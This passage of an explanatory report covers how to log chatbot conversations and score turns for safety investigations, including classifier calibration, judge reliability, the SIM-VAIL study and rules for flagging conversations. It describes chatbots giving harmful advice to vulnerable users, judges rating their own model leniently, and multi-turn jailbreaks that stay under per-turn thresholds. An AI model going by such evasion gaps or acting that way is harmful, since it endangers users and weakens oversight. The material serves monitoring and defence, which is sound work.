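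The field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* overlaps with a good incident record only in part.

| Part of the record | Field in the conventions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation identifier | Yes | Required only when available |
| Turn number, branch, account | No | |
| Model and settings | Requested and actual model, temperature, seed, length limit, token counts | Mostly recommended |
| System prompt, input, output | Yes, one field for each | Off by default |
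| System prompt version | No, although an agent can have a version | |
| Tool name | Yes | Recommended |
| Tool instructions and results | Yes | Off by default |
| Risk score | A general evaluation event with a name, number, label and explanation | Depends on the operator running an evaluator |
| Classifier version, threshold, action | No | |
| Withheld or edited replies, human decisions | No | |

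A company that turns on the standard instrumentation and changes nothing else will therefore have the model's name and the token counts for turn 5 but none of the words. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* leaves the words out by default because of storage costs, regulation, and the need to give some people access to technical data and others access to what users wrote. For live products, it recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the trace. Software that supports this should upload the content even for turns that sampling leaves out of the trace, which suits an incident log. But the document has only a "TODO" where it should describe a common way to record the references, so each company has to devise its own.

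A company that puts the content directly in the trace will run into the storage problem. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, explains that earlier versions of the conventions created one event per message. Version 1.37 replaced these events with fields that hold the whole chat history, because long conversations had produced many small events that were hard to search. The new format makes it easier for an engineer to inspect one call, but it is also the one that stores 5.05 million tokens. A company can keep calls easy to inspect and still reduce storage if its software splits the history up again on arrival and stores each message once.

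OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an evaluation event that can hold risk scores, though it is a poor fit. The event records the result of judging a model's output for quality, accuracy or other characteristics, such as relevance. An operator could use it to store "harm to the user, 0.35". It is less suited to scoring the user's message, and the threshold and the classifier's version would have to go into extra fields or the free-text explanation.

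Microsoft's own version of the OpenTelemetry software can also record each check by a safety filter, with the risk category, severity, score, decision and reason. The documentation's example includes the filter's name but no version or threshold. The example also starts with a decision to allow the text and then updates it to a denial, so a company should check whether its log keeps the earlier decision.

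Products described as following the conventions may still depart from them. Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry* describes the traces from a gateway that passes requests on to AI models as following the conventions, but the traces store the prompt and the reply under names that are not on OpenTelemetry's list, and they include a user identifier only if the developer adds one. An investigator who searches by the standard names would find no text and might conclude that the company had kept none. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that fitting the conventions to each new framework takes substantial engineering time, and that the project is testing whether AI agents can do much of this work under engineers' review.

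OpenTelemetry is still a sensible base because it already has names for half the fields a company needs. The company has to turn on recording of message content and add its own fields for order, display, scoring and review.

### What governments advise

There is little official advice on what an AI log should contain. In a March report based on three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after release, including incident monitoring.

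The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends logging account and session identifiers, prompts, the version of the model and system prompt, retrieved documents, tool calls and their approval, and outputs and their destinations. It also recommends keeping a history of changes to models, permissions, plug-ins and safety filters, which a turn's record cannot easily hold. A company should keep that history beside the conversation log, since a change may explain why later conversations look different. Ezell and colleagues similarly want developers to keep a change log for every model version.

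The list is for security incidents, so it leaves out risk scores and, for tool results, includes the status and the amount of data returned. Those two details would help reveal a large theft of data, but they would not preserve a command hidden in a web page.

For cases where full prompts are too sensitive to store, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing redacted text, or a hash with the time, user and model. Nobody can recover a message from its hash, so a reviewer who has only the hash can't tell what was said. If someone else kept a word-for-word copy of the message, the company can use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine. An operator that stores only hashes will therefore depend mostly on other people's copies as evidence of what was said.

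### How gaps appear in an investigation

Missing fields rarely look like missing fields. They tend to lead the investigator to a plausible but wrong conclusion.

In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had modified the system prompt to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. An investigator with only the messages and replies might have blamed the training data or suspected users of provoking the responses. If each record identifies the system prompt version, the investigator can see that the odd replies all came from one version, which makes the cause easy to find. Keeping only the current system prompt helps little, because the company will probably have corrected it before the investigation starts.

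Every model has a limit on how much text it can receive, and when a conversation grows too long, the software may silently truncate it by dropping the oldest turns. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy at turn 3, and at turn 90 the assistant recommends a recipe with almonds. In the log, the assistant seems to have ignored the allergy, but the software had dropped that turn before sending the conversation to the model. Fixing this takes a different change from fixing a model that received the warning and ignored it. An investigator can check for truncation by comparing the provider's count of input tokens with the length of the stored conversation. If the conversation is 60,000 tokens long and the provider counted 30,000, about half of it never reached the model.

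The log may also be shorter than the input. The OpenTelemetry conventions allow software to truncate messages when it records them, so the model may have read a paragraph that the investigator cannot see. A record should mark both kinds of truncation.

When software overwrites earlier branches of a conversation, the log can contradict the user's evidence. If a user produces a screenshot of a dangerous reply and the company finds a harmless one at the same turn, it may accuse her of forging the screenshot, when she may only have asked for a new reply after taking it. Overwriting can also hide a user's persistence. If the assistant refused a request five times and complied on the sixth, a log that keeps only the last version shows a single request and immediate compliance.

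The woman's score rose from 0.25 at turn 4 to 0.35 at turn 5. The conversation may have been getting worse, or the company may have installed a new classifier overnight. Changes in the number of flags over weeks or months are ambiguous for the same reason. If the log records the classifier version used at each turn, an investigator can run one of those versions over all eight turns to get comparable scores. An investigator who doesn't know the versions can still rescore the turns with the current classifier, but can't explain why the system let the original replies through.

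Missing links between conversations are the hardest gap to notice in a log. Without an account identifier, an investigator cannot connect a conversation about a polite note to a sister with an earlier one about tablets. The company may also misjudge the extent of a problem, because 40 flagged conversations could come from 40 people or from one person in serious trouble. Account identifiers don't fully solve this, because family members may share an account and one person may have several. An investigator should therefore look for signs that the user has changed before treating linked conversations as one person's history.

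## Scoring each turn

The record of turn 5 in the conversation about the tablets contains a score of 0.35 from a classifier that read only that turn. The operator had chosen the kind of scorer, what it would read and which harm it would look for. Changing any of these could have changed the score.

### What the scorer reads

A scorer can read the user's message, the reply, the two together, or the two together with all the turns before them.

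Separate scores for the message and the reply, such as those from OpenAI's moderation service, show which one caused a flag. A high score for the message and a low one for the reply often mean that a user in trouble got a decent answer. But a reply is easy to misjudge without the message it answers. "Yes, that should be fine" may be about a recipe or an overdose, and OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. Scoring the message and reply together avoids most of these mistakes.

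In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored pairs in SIM-VAIL, their test with simulated users, so that a change in the score would reflect a change in what the chatbot had just done. A judge that rereads the conversation so far at each turn may give turn nine a high score because of something in turn six.

Suppose the conversation about the tablets had a ninth turn, in which the woman asks for a soup recipe and gets one. The scores might look like this (all of them are invented):

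| Turn | Pair alone | Pair with all earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| 6. She wants to stop the tablets without asking her doctor | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 7. She has stopped and may break off contact with her sister | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 8. She asks for a polite note to her sister | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 9. She asks for a soup recipe | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Only the scores with context reflect what the polite note means, but they also stay high at turn 9, where the assistant did nothing wrong. An investigator looking for the point where the assistant's behaviour changed should start with the pair scores, then use the scores with context to judge how serious a turn was. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that pair scores miss how earlier turns change the meaning of later ones. They left scoring with context for future work because it needs many more calls to a judge with long inputs.

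Two compromises require less computation. An operator can show the judge the whole conversation but have it score only the last reply, and do this only for selected turns, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did in a later experiment. Or the judge can read the conversation once, at the end, and point to the evidence. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of companion chatbots, the judge labels the whole dialogue safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, lists the replies responsible, with excerpts. A reviewer then knows which replies to check first but has no series of scores to follow.

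Some failures can't be tied to a specific reply. The judge in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations about adolescent mental health, cites the messages that made an action necessary. If the chatbot never replied, the judge records a failure without citing a chatbot message. A log needs a similar way to record omissions, because the assistant's worst failure in the tablets conversation was never suggesting a call to the doctor.

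### Who assigns the score

A small classifier takes little compute and is quick enough to run before the user sees the reply. Its main weakness is that it can miss harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four dedicated guard models and six general-purpose language models on the same items. The general models flagged 32.9 per cent of harmless items on average, and all four guard models flagged fewer. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 per cent of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 per cent. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it was bound to miss many of the others. The items were single-turn and in English, and the models are small and no longer new, so operators should rely on the overall pattern rather than the exact rates.

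A large model with a rubric (written definitions of each harm and each score) can look for a new kind of harm as soon as someone has described it, but it is slower than a purpose-built scorer. *ProbGuard* (2026) compares three large models used as judges with one such scorer. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, took 6,009 seconds to label the test set. The purpose-built scorer was faster and more accurate, though its developers ran the comparison. The delay hardly matters when someone reviews a log a week later, but it rules out a slow judge for live moderation.

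Large judges can also give different verdicts when they grade the same answers again. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a test in which the same judge graded the same answers twice. The total moved by about one point, but the outcome changed for 21.2 per cent of the prompts. That judge was comparing the quality of ordinary answers, and safety scoring may be steadier. Still, an investigator works with individual turns and can't rely on a stable total. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps up to a point. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95 per cent chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs.

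Running a judge several times doesn't correct an error it makes every time. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small model Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts on one benchmark, with an agreement of 0.992 where 1 is perfect, but it changed 18.9 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing. Weilnhammer and colleagues found another consistent error, in which judges rated replies from their own model 0.9 points less concerning on a ten-point scale than other judges did. A company should therefore avoid scoring its assistant with the model the assistant runs on.

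People are the most expensive scorers. Weilnhammer and colleagues paid doctors $65 a session, which typically covered 16 turns in 22 minutes, or about $4 and 1.4 minutes a turn. At that rate, rating each of the 6,329 turns in their study once would have cost nearly $26,000 and taken 145 hours. An operator can realistically have people check a sample of the automatic scores and read the turns that matter most, but has to leave the rest to software.

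### One number for each kind of harm

Combining a turn's scores into one number can hide its most serious harm. If a scorer rates 13 kinds of harm from 1 to 10, a turn that gets 10 for encouraging self-harm and 1 for everything else averages 1.7, less than a turn that gets 2 for everything.

Separate scores also help the investigator decide what to do next. OpenAI's service scores 13 categories, including self-harm "intent", where the speaker plans to hurt themselves, and self-harm "instructions", where the text explains how. A user who expresses intent needs help, and an assistant that gives instructions in a reply needs to be fixed. None of the 13 categories clearly covers advice to stop taking a prescribed medicine, so low scores in all of them would be little evidence that the conversation about the tablets was harmless.

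A score of 0 can mean that the classifier did not check a category. For example, when a developer sends OpenAI's service an image without text, the service returns 0 for every category that supports only text. The service also lists the types of input that each score covers, and the log should keep that list.

An overall score is nearly enough for sorting mild conversations from severe ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that a single underlying pattern, running from good care to general harm, accounted for 62.4 per cent of the variation across their 13 dimensions. One overall score tracked this pattern almost perfectly (r = 0.97, a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking). The next pattern accounted for 8.5 per cent and separated relationship harms, such as dependence on the chatbot, from overt harms, such as endorsing violence. A company would need quite different fixes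 for these two kinds of harm.

A judge that gives all the scores in one call may let its general impression affect each of them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) studied this "halo" in language models marking school essays and found that asking for each criterion in a separate call roughly halved it. *SAFE-Teen* also scored one criterion at a time, and got more ratings with a clear majority. With 13 categories, however, this means 13 calls for every turn.

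### SIM-VAIL

SIM-VAIL is the most detailed study so far of turn-level scores over a conversation. Weilnhammer and colleagues combined five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief or permission for something risky, to make 30 user profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for 810 conversations in all. Conversations could last up to ten turns, and the median was eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored every pair from 1 to 10 on the 13 risk dimensions, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored every conversation as a whole.

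Scores for concerning behaviour rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. The researchers also grouped the 810 series of scores by shape and settled on four types:

| Type | Course of the scores |
|---|---|
| Low risk | Stay low throughout |
| Gradual escalation | Climb turn by turn |
| Early escalation | Climb soon after the first turn and stay high |
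| Recovery | Climb, then fall |

A reviewer who sees only the end of a conversation can't tell whether it escalated gradually or early, or whether it recovered from a problem or never had one. These types of conversation overlap, however. They scored 0.32 on a measure of separation where 1 means perfectly distinct groups, so they are convenient descriptions rather than naturally distinct categories.

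The average of a conversation's turn-level scores correlated with its conversation-level score at r = 0.87, so scoring each pair alone lost fairly little for ranking conversations. But the study included some chatbots that were nearly always safe and others that were often harmful, and such a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to reach. The correlation also doesn't show that any single turn was scored correctly.

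Next, the researchers looked for the first reply in each conversation that scored 7 or more and tried changing one message. In the first experiment, they replaced the user message just before that reply with a calmer version and had the chatbot answer that instead. For comparison, they also had it answer the original message again, since a reply chosen for its high score tends to score lower on a second attempt anyway. The calmer message led to much less concerning replies. In the second experiment, they rewrote the chatbot's own reply to be safer and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in an unaltered copy of the conversation. Over the following five turns, the difference averaged 0.41 points and did not significantly fade.

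The second result is evidence that a chatbot's earlier reply causes later ones to be worse, which the chat logs studied by Mehta and colleagues could not show. The effect is modest, at less than half a point out of ten, and part of it may have come through the simulated user, who also responded to the safer reply. The paper gives the number of conversations as 518 in one place and 482 in another.

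The rise in scores over turns is harder to interpret. The simulated users had instructions to plan messages likely to make the chatbot fail, so the scores may have risen because the users pushed harder. Most conversations also stopped early, when the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed or that the exchange was complete, so a conversation that stopped at its worst point had no chance to recover. When grouping the series by shape, the researchers filled in the missing turns by repeating the last score, which would keep the score high after a bad ending. The statistical test for the rise appears to use more data points than the 6,329 turns that took place, so it may include these repeated scores too.

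The researchers checked the effect of stopping early by continuing 766 conversations to the tenth turn. The average conversation-level score rose by only 0.23 points, so early stopping doesn't seem to have distorted the overall picture much, although 16.5 per cent of the conversations changed type. The check doesn't remove the effect of pressure from the simulated users. SIM-VAIL is good evidence that scores climb when a vulnerable person keeps pushing a chatbot towards something harmful, but simulated users can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

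Another weakness of the turn-level scores is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the nine chatbots, so it scored its own replies in 90 conversations. The researchers' test suggests it would have been lenient.

### How far raters agree on one turn

To check the automatic scores, Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors to rate single pairs of messages for how concerning the chatbot's reply was. The doctors gave 488 ratings of 375 pairs. Their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at r = 0.49, and with each other at r = 0.41 where two doctors had rated the same pair.

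The judge thus agreed with a doctor at least as well as another doctor did, but its scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the doctors' scores (the correlation was 0.49, and 0.49² = 0.24). The sample contained similar numbers of turns at every score level, and the correlation would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where most turns are harmless. None of the ten doctors who stated a specialty was a psychiatrist.

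Part of the disagreement comes from the doctors, so even a perfect scorer could not match one doctor closely. If all the doctors shared one underlying view and differed from it only at random, the highest correlation any scorer could reach with a single doctor would be √0.41, or 0.64. The judge's correlation with the shared view would then be 0.49 / 0.64, or about 0.77.

Experts may not share a view, however. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses about mental health using the same instructions. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a measure where 0.40 is usually the acceptable minimum. They differed systematically because each followed a coherent clinical philosophy, so averaging their ratings would conceal a real dispute. Training can help, but the ten clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* still disagreed after two sessions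 meant to align them. On the narrower subject of suicide risk, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports good agreement between a judge and experienced clinicians who followed a rigorous procedure. When the judge differed from them, it was usually stricter.

Scores are more dependable for groups of turns. When Weilnhammer and colleagues divided the judge's scores into five bands, the doctors' average rating rose with every band. An investigator can therefore say with some confidence that turns scored 9 or 10 are worse on the whole than turns scored 5 or 6. For a single turn, the score is about as informative as one more doctor's opinion, and the difference between 6 and 7 is too small to support a finding. If a finding depends on one turn, at least two people should read it in context, and the log should record each reader's judgement and reasons.

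### What a score of 0.8 means

The last two figures in this table are invented, but they illustrate how far a real classifier can fall short of the 80 harmful turns in 100 that good calibration would give.

| Classifier | Truly harmful, of 100 turns scored near 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 80 |
| Overconfident | 55 |
| Well calibrated on a test set where half the turns were harmful, then used where 1 in 100 is | 4 |

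The last row is the most likely to surprise an operator. Suppose that the classifier scores 8 per cent of harmful turns and 2 per cent of harmless ones near 0.8. In a test set with equal numbers of each, four out of five turns with that score are harmful. Among 10,000 live turns, of which 100 are harmful, eight harmful turns and 198 harmless ones score near 0.8, so only about 4 per cent of turns with that score are harmful. The share is lower because harmful turns are rarer in the live traffic.

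OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the service's scores as calibrated to reflect likelihood. That may hold for the data OpenAI used, but a company has to check it on its own traffic. It can take 100 turns scored near 0.8, have people label them without seeing the scores, and count the harmful ones. If they label 80 as harmful, the true share probably lies between 72 and 88 per cent, before allowing for labelling mistakes. Nobody should read the percentages in the Raines' complaint as probabilities without a similar check.

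There is a simple correction for overconfidence, called temperature scaling. The software divides the difference between the raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe" by a constant *T* before turning it into a risk score:

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − s)/T))

The earlier raw scores of 3 and 1 originally gave 0.88, and with *T* = 2.7 they give 0.68. Hu chose *T* for each of the six general-purpose models by fitting it to labelled examples. The values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank to between about a third and a sixth of its former size. Applying *T* doesn't change the order of the turns or any decision made at 0.5. But a turn that falls from 0.88 to 0.68 drops below a threshold of 0.7, so the operator has to reset the threshold.

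A well-calibrated classifier can still miss many harmful items. Before the correction, OLMo-2-7B had the smallest gap of the five models that Hu ranked, yet it missed 54 per cent of harmful items. Conversely, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that two of the guard models best at telling safe from unsafe text gave less reliable confidence figures than a new model with an average gap of 8.75 points.

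Rubric scores have to be read differently from probabilities. In SIM-VAIL, a score of 7 out of 10 indicates how concerning a reply is, not a 70 per cent chance of harm.

### Rescoring old turns

A classifier's product name may not identify its version. OpenAI calls its moderation model "omni-moderation-latest", plans to keep upgrading it, and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. The log should therefore record the date and the most specific version the supplier discloses.

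To measure how much a model update can change scores, Sunkavalli had older and newer versions of several models grade the same essays. All five version changes shifted the scores, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, a shift of that size would raise a turn's score from 0.60 to above a threshold of 0.70, even though its text was the same. Although the study used essays rather than safety incidents, a company can detect shifts the same way, by keeping a fixed set of examples and scoring them again after every update. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, and the smallest required about 100.

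Rescoring old turns can reveal harm that the earlier classifier missed, but the new score belongs beside the old one. For turn 7 of the conversation about the tablets, the log might read:

| Scored on | Classifier | Score | Threshold | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2026 | Version 3.1 | 0.45 | 0.70 | No |
| 5 October 2026 | Version 3.4 | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes, on review |

If the log held only the new score, an investigator might blame the reviewers for ignoring a warning in September, even though the classifier was at fault.

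The company should rescore the whole conversation and some ordinary ones too, because a stricter classifier will raise scores everywhere, and a reviewer who rescores only the suspicious turns will mistake the rise for new evidence about them. It should also run the new version twice. *Behind Aggregate Scores* recommends comparing any change of set-up with an unchanged repeat, so that chance variation isn't mistaken for an effect of the change. Rerunning version 3.1 is also useful, because if it no longer returns a score close to 0.45, something besides the version has changed, perhaps the text it received. A company that runs its own classifier can keep old versions for this purpose, but one that rents a judge may not be able to. The provider of one of Sunkavalli's judges withdrew access to it in the middle of the study.

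## Combining turn scores to choose which conversations to review

A company with a million logged conversations cannot have people read them all. Its software has to combine each conversation's turn scores into one score, so that people can focus on the highest-scoring conversations. The same turn scores can produce a high or low conversation score, depending on the rule used to combine them.

The conversation about the tablets is a good test because it ended badly even though no turn reached the 0.7 threshold. Its eight turns scored 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.30.

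### The highest score and the average

The simplest rule scores a conversation by its highest turn-level score, which is 0.45 here. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a version in which a conversation counts as unsafe if the classifier labels any reply unsafe. The rule flags the same conversations that a threshold on single turns would.

It also produces more false alarms as conversations get longer. Suppose each harmless turn has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless conversation of eight turns then has a 0.8 per cent chance of being flagged, and one of 100 turns has a 9.5 per cent chance.

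The average of the eight scores is 2.10 / 8, or 0.26. An operator might give later turns more weight, since conversations tend to get worse as they go on. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) examined a rule in which the weights rise evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last. This rule gives the woman's conversation a score of 3.45 / 12, or 0.29.

No other choice of weights would have brought the average to 0.7. Call the highest score *M*. Every score *s* is at most *M*, and no weight *w* is negative, so

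w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ ≤ w₁M + … + wₙM = M × (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Dividing both sides by the sum of the weights leaves the weighted average on the left and *M* on the right.

A lower threshold for averages, such as 0.25, would have flagged this conversation. But if the woman had followed the eight turns that mattered with 20 questions about recipes, each scoring 0.02, the plain average would have fallen to 0.09. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that average scores closely matched conversation-level scores, but their conversations had at most ten turns, which left little room for such dilution.

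### The cumulative sum

A cumulative sum adds up evidence instead of averaging it. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for continuous inspection, where a small but lasting change matters more than one odd measurement. At each turn, the software adds the new score, subtracts a fixed allowance, and replaces any negative result with zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + score − allowance)

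The allowance should be somewhat higher than the score of a typical harmless turn. The sum then stays near zero in a harmless conversation and climbs during a run of raised scores. With an allowance of 0.15 and an alarm at 0.8, the conversation about the tablets looks like this:

| Turn | Score | Score minus 0.15 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
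| 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.05 |

The alarm comes at turn 7, after the woman has stopped taking her tablets but before she asks for the note to her sister. The sum was last zero at turn 2, so that is a sensible place for a reviewer to start reading.

A cumulative sum cannot replace the highest-score rule. In the homework conversation, turn nine scored 0.35, turn twelve scored 0.81, and the other twelve turns scored under 0.1. The sum falls between the two high scores and never exceeds 0.76, so it raises no alarm, although a threshold of 0.7 on single turns flags the conversation at turn twelve. An operator should run both rules and keep a separate sum for each category of harm.

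The settings above suit the woman's conversation, but with an allowance of 0.25, the sum would end at 0.50 and nobody would read the conversation. Too small an allowance causes false alarms. If harmless turns average 0.17, an allowance of 0.15 lets the sum grow by 0.02 a turn, and a harmless conversation sets off the alarm after about 40 turns. The operator has to choose the settings using real conversations, including long ones, and test them on others.

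Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, used a cumulative sum to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to abandon its safety rules. They first converted each score to log-odds, a scale on which a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 counts for slightly more than a rise from 0.50 to 0.90. With an overconfident classifier, a single mistaken score could therefore add a great deal to the sum. To measure what the sum contributed, they ran their system with and without it:

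| | With the sum | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88.7% | 93.8% |
| False positive rate | 7.9% | 13.8% |
| Average warning before the model complied | 1.11 turns | 1.49 turns |

The sum removed more than 40 per cent of the false alarms, but the system missed more attacks and gave later warnings. Real traffic would probably produce more false alarms than the test, because a language model wrote the harmless conversations and the researchers replaced any in which a classifier flagged a turn. Even at a false-alarm rate of 7.9 per cent, a million harmless conversations would produce 79,000 flags.

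Yan and colleagues also cite a proof that no other method detects a change faster at the same rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that the measurements are independent and that their behaviour before and after the change is known. Neither assumption holds for a conversation, where each reply depends on earlier turns.

### Peak plus accumulation

Corll proposes a formula that starts from the highest score and adds to it. He wrote it for a filter that sits between an application and a model and has to decide within microseconds, without calling another language model. The filter searches each user message for several kinds of suspicious wording. Each kind has a fixed weight, and a turn's score is the sum of the weights it matches, up to 1. The conversation's score is then

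highest turn score + 0.45 × (share of turns scoring above zero) + bonuses

with a maximum of 1 and a threshold of 0.7. The formula adds 0.15 for each kind of suspicious wording beyond the first, 0.2 if the scores rise over three or more turns in a row, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message.

Most messages match none of the patterns, so most turns score exactly zero. The classifier in the conversation about the tablets never returns zero, and few language-model classifiers do. An operator who uses the formula with such a classifier has to set a floor, below which a turn does not count. With a floor of 0.20, six of the woman's eight turns count:

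0.45 + 0.45 × 6/8 = 0.79

The two 0.45s match only by coincidence, since one is her highest score and the other is Corll's setting. The result is above 0.7 even before bonuses.

Without a floor, every turn of every conversation counts, and the formula always adds the full 0.45. A harmless conversation with seven turns at 0.02 and one at 0.25 would then score 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70, and the software would flag it. With the floor, only one of the eight turns counts, so the score is 0.31.

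The height of the floor also affects which conversations are flagged. At 0.30, only four of the woman's turns count, so her conversation scores 0.68 and the software does not flag it. The log should record the rule, its version and all its settings alongside the combined score. Otherwise an investigator cannot tell whether the software missed a conversation because the classifier was weak or because the floor was badly chosen.

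The bonuses also need care. In one place Corll gives the bonus for rising scores to any run of three or more turns, but in another only to a run at the end of the conversation. The woman's scores rose for seven turns and then fell, so she keeps the bonus under the first description but loses it at turn 8 under the second. The bonus for repetition is large enough to reach the threshold by itself, so a user could be flagged just for resending a long question because the answer keeps failing to load.

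### How well the formula did

Corll tested the formula on 10,654 conversations, of which 588 were attacks. The formula flagged 534 of the attacks (a recall of 90.8 per cent) and 121 of the 10,066 harmless conversations (a false positive rate of 1.20 per cent). Of the conversations it flagged, 81.5 per cent were attacks.

Almost all the attacks were synthetic. Corll wrote nine by hand and assembled the other 579 conversations from sentences in a collection of single-message attacks. As a result, a whole group of attacks had the same score. When he raised the persistence factor from 0.375 to 0.400, they crossed the threshold together, and recall jumped from 77.4 to 89.8 per cent. Real attacks are unlikely to be so uniform.

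The harmless conversations were more realistic, since 10,000 of them came from WildChat. However, Corll kept only conversations in which every turn was labeled non-toxic, which removes many of the harmless conversations most likely to cause false alarms. He also says he chose the settings on separate data, but his chart of those trials lists the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations as the final test. If the data were the same, the results somewhat overstate how well the method works.

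The recall figure counts jailbreak attempts, whether or not a model complied. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets count every attempt as a jailbreak and others count only successes. Investigators should ask which definition a supplier's recall figure uses, because a filter can catch many failed attempts and still miss the conversations in which the assistant did harm.

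Corll also ran the formula on two collections of attacks in which no message looked suspicious by itself. Neither the formula nor the weighted average detected any of them. He left these results out of his main figures because he thinks pattern matching can't detect such attacks.

That fairly describes the filter's purpose, but combination rules in general fail this way. If every turn scores zero, the highest score and the average are zero, and a cumulative sum never rises. A harmless conversation can have the same series of zeros, so a formula that receives only the scores must give both the same result. A better formula could have flagged the conversation about the tablets only because its scores, though low, were higher than usual for six turns.

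### Scorers that use the earlier turns

The alternative is to change what the scorer reads. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, a preprint, name the problem Conversational Risk Accumulation and define it formally. Let *g* be a score computed from one turn alone, with threshold *τ*, and let *G* be a score that also uses the turns before it, with threshold *θ*. A conversation shows Conversational Risk Accumulation if it violates a policy as a whole and

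max g(tᵢ) < τ, while max G(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ for some function G

The conversation about the tablets is an example. Its highest score was 0.45 when each turn was scored alone, but the classifier that read all the earlier turns gave turn 7 a score of 0.85. With that classifier's scores, even the highest-score rule would have flagged the conversation.

The definition depends on the classifier, so a conversation may meet it under one classifier version and not the next. Its last condition is too easy to satisfy, because a function that gives every conversation the top score would qualify. To be useful, *G* also has to score harmless conversations below its threshold.

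Mishra and colleagues built a scorer from three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information the replies have revealed, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. They tried two ways of combining the signals, a weighted sum and a small neural network trained on how the signals change from turn to turn. They compared both with language models that read the whole transcript.

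Their main test set has 1,200 artificial conversations of eight user turns each. Half are harmful, and half are harmless but on matching topics. They also made a reworded version of this set. They tested most of the methods on another set, which mixes 750 attacks that they describe as human-written with 222 real harmless chats. The results below are AUROC values, the chance that a randomly picked harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

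| Method | Artificial | Reworded | Human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the signals | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.063 |
| Trained network, steadier version | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | Not reported |
| Llama Guard 3, whole transcript | Not reported | 0.996 (larger set) | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard, whole transcript | Not reported | 0.992 (larger set) | 0.997 |

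The weighted sum did little better than guessing on the artificial conversations and ranked the human-written attacks almost exactly backwards. The trained network did much better, but a less stable version fell from 0.993 to 0.829 after rewording, which suggests it had partly learned the phrases in the artificial conversations. The models that read everything did best overall, but Llama Guard 3 dropped to 0.695, so a near-perfect result on artificial conversations doesn't guarantee a good result on others.

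Mishra and colleagues rule out GPT-4o-mini for live use because it is slow, costs money and requires sending transcripts to another company. A delay of a few seconds is harmless when reviewing a log afterwards. They put the cost at about $0.0003 per eight-turn conversation, or about $300 for a million, though real conversations can be far longer. Sending transcripts to another company is still a privacy concern.

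The preprint gives several reasons for caution about the network. At the threshold chosen on artificial conversations, the less steady version caught only 21 per cent of the human-written attacks, even though it ranked them well (0.919). When the researchers trained the network on four types of attack and tested it on a fifth, the average AUROC was at most 0.647, and for some types it was below 0.5. The preprint also reports conflicting false positive rates on ordinary chats for the steadier version with one of its thresholds, zero in the text and 60 per cent in a table.

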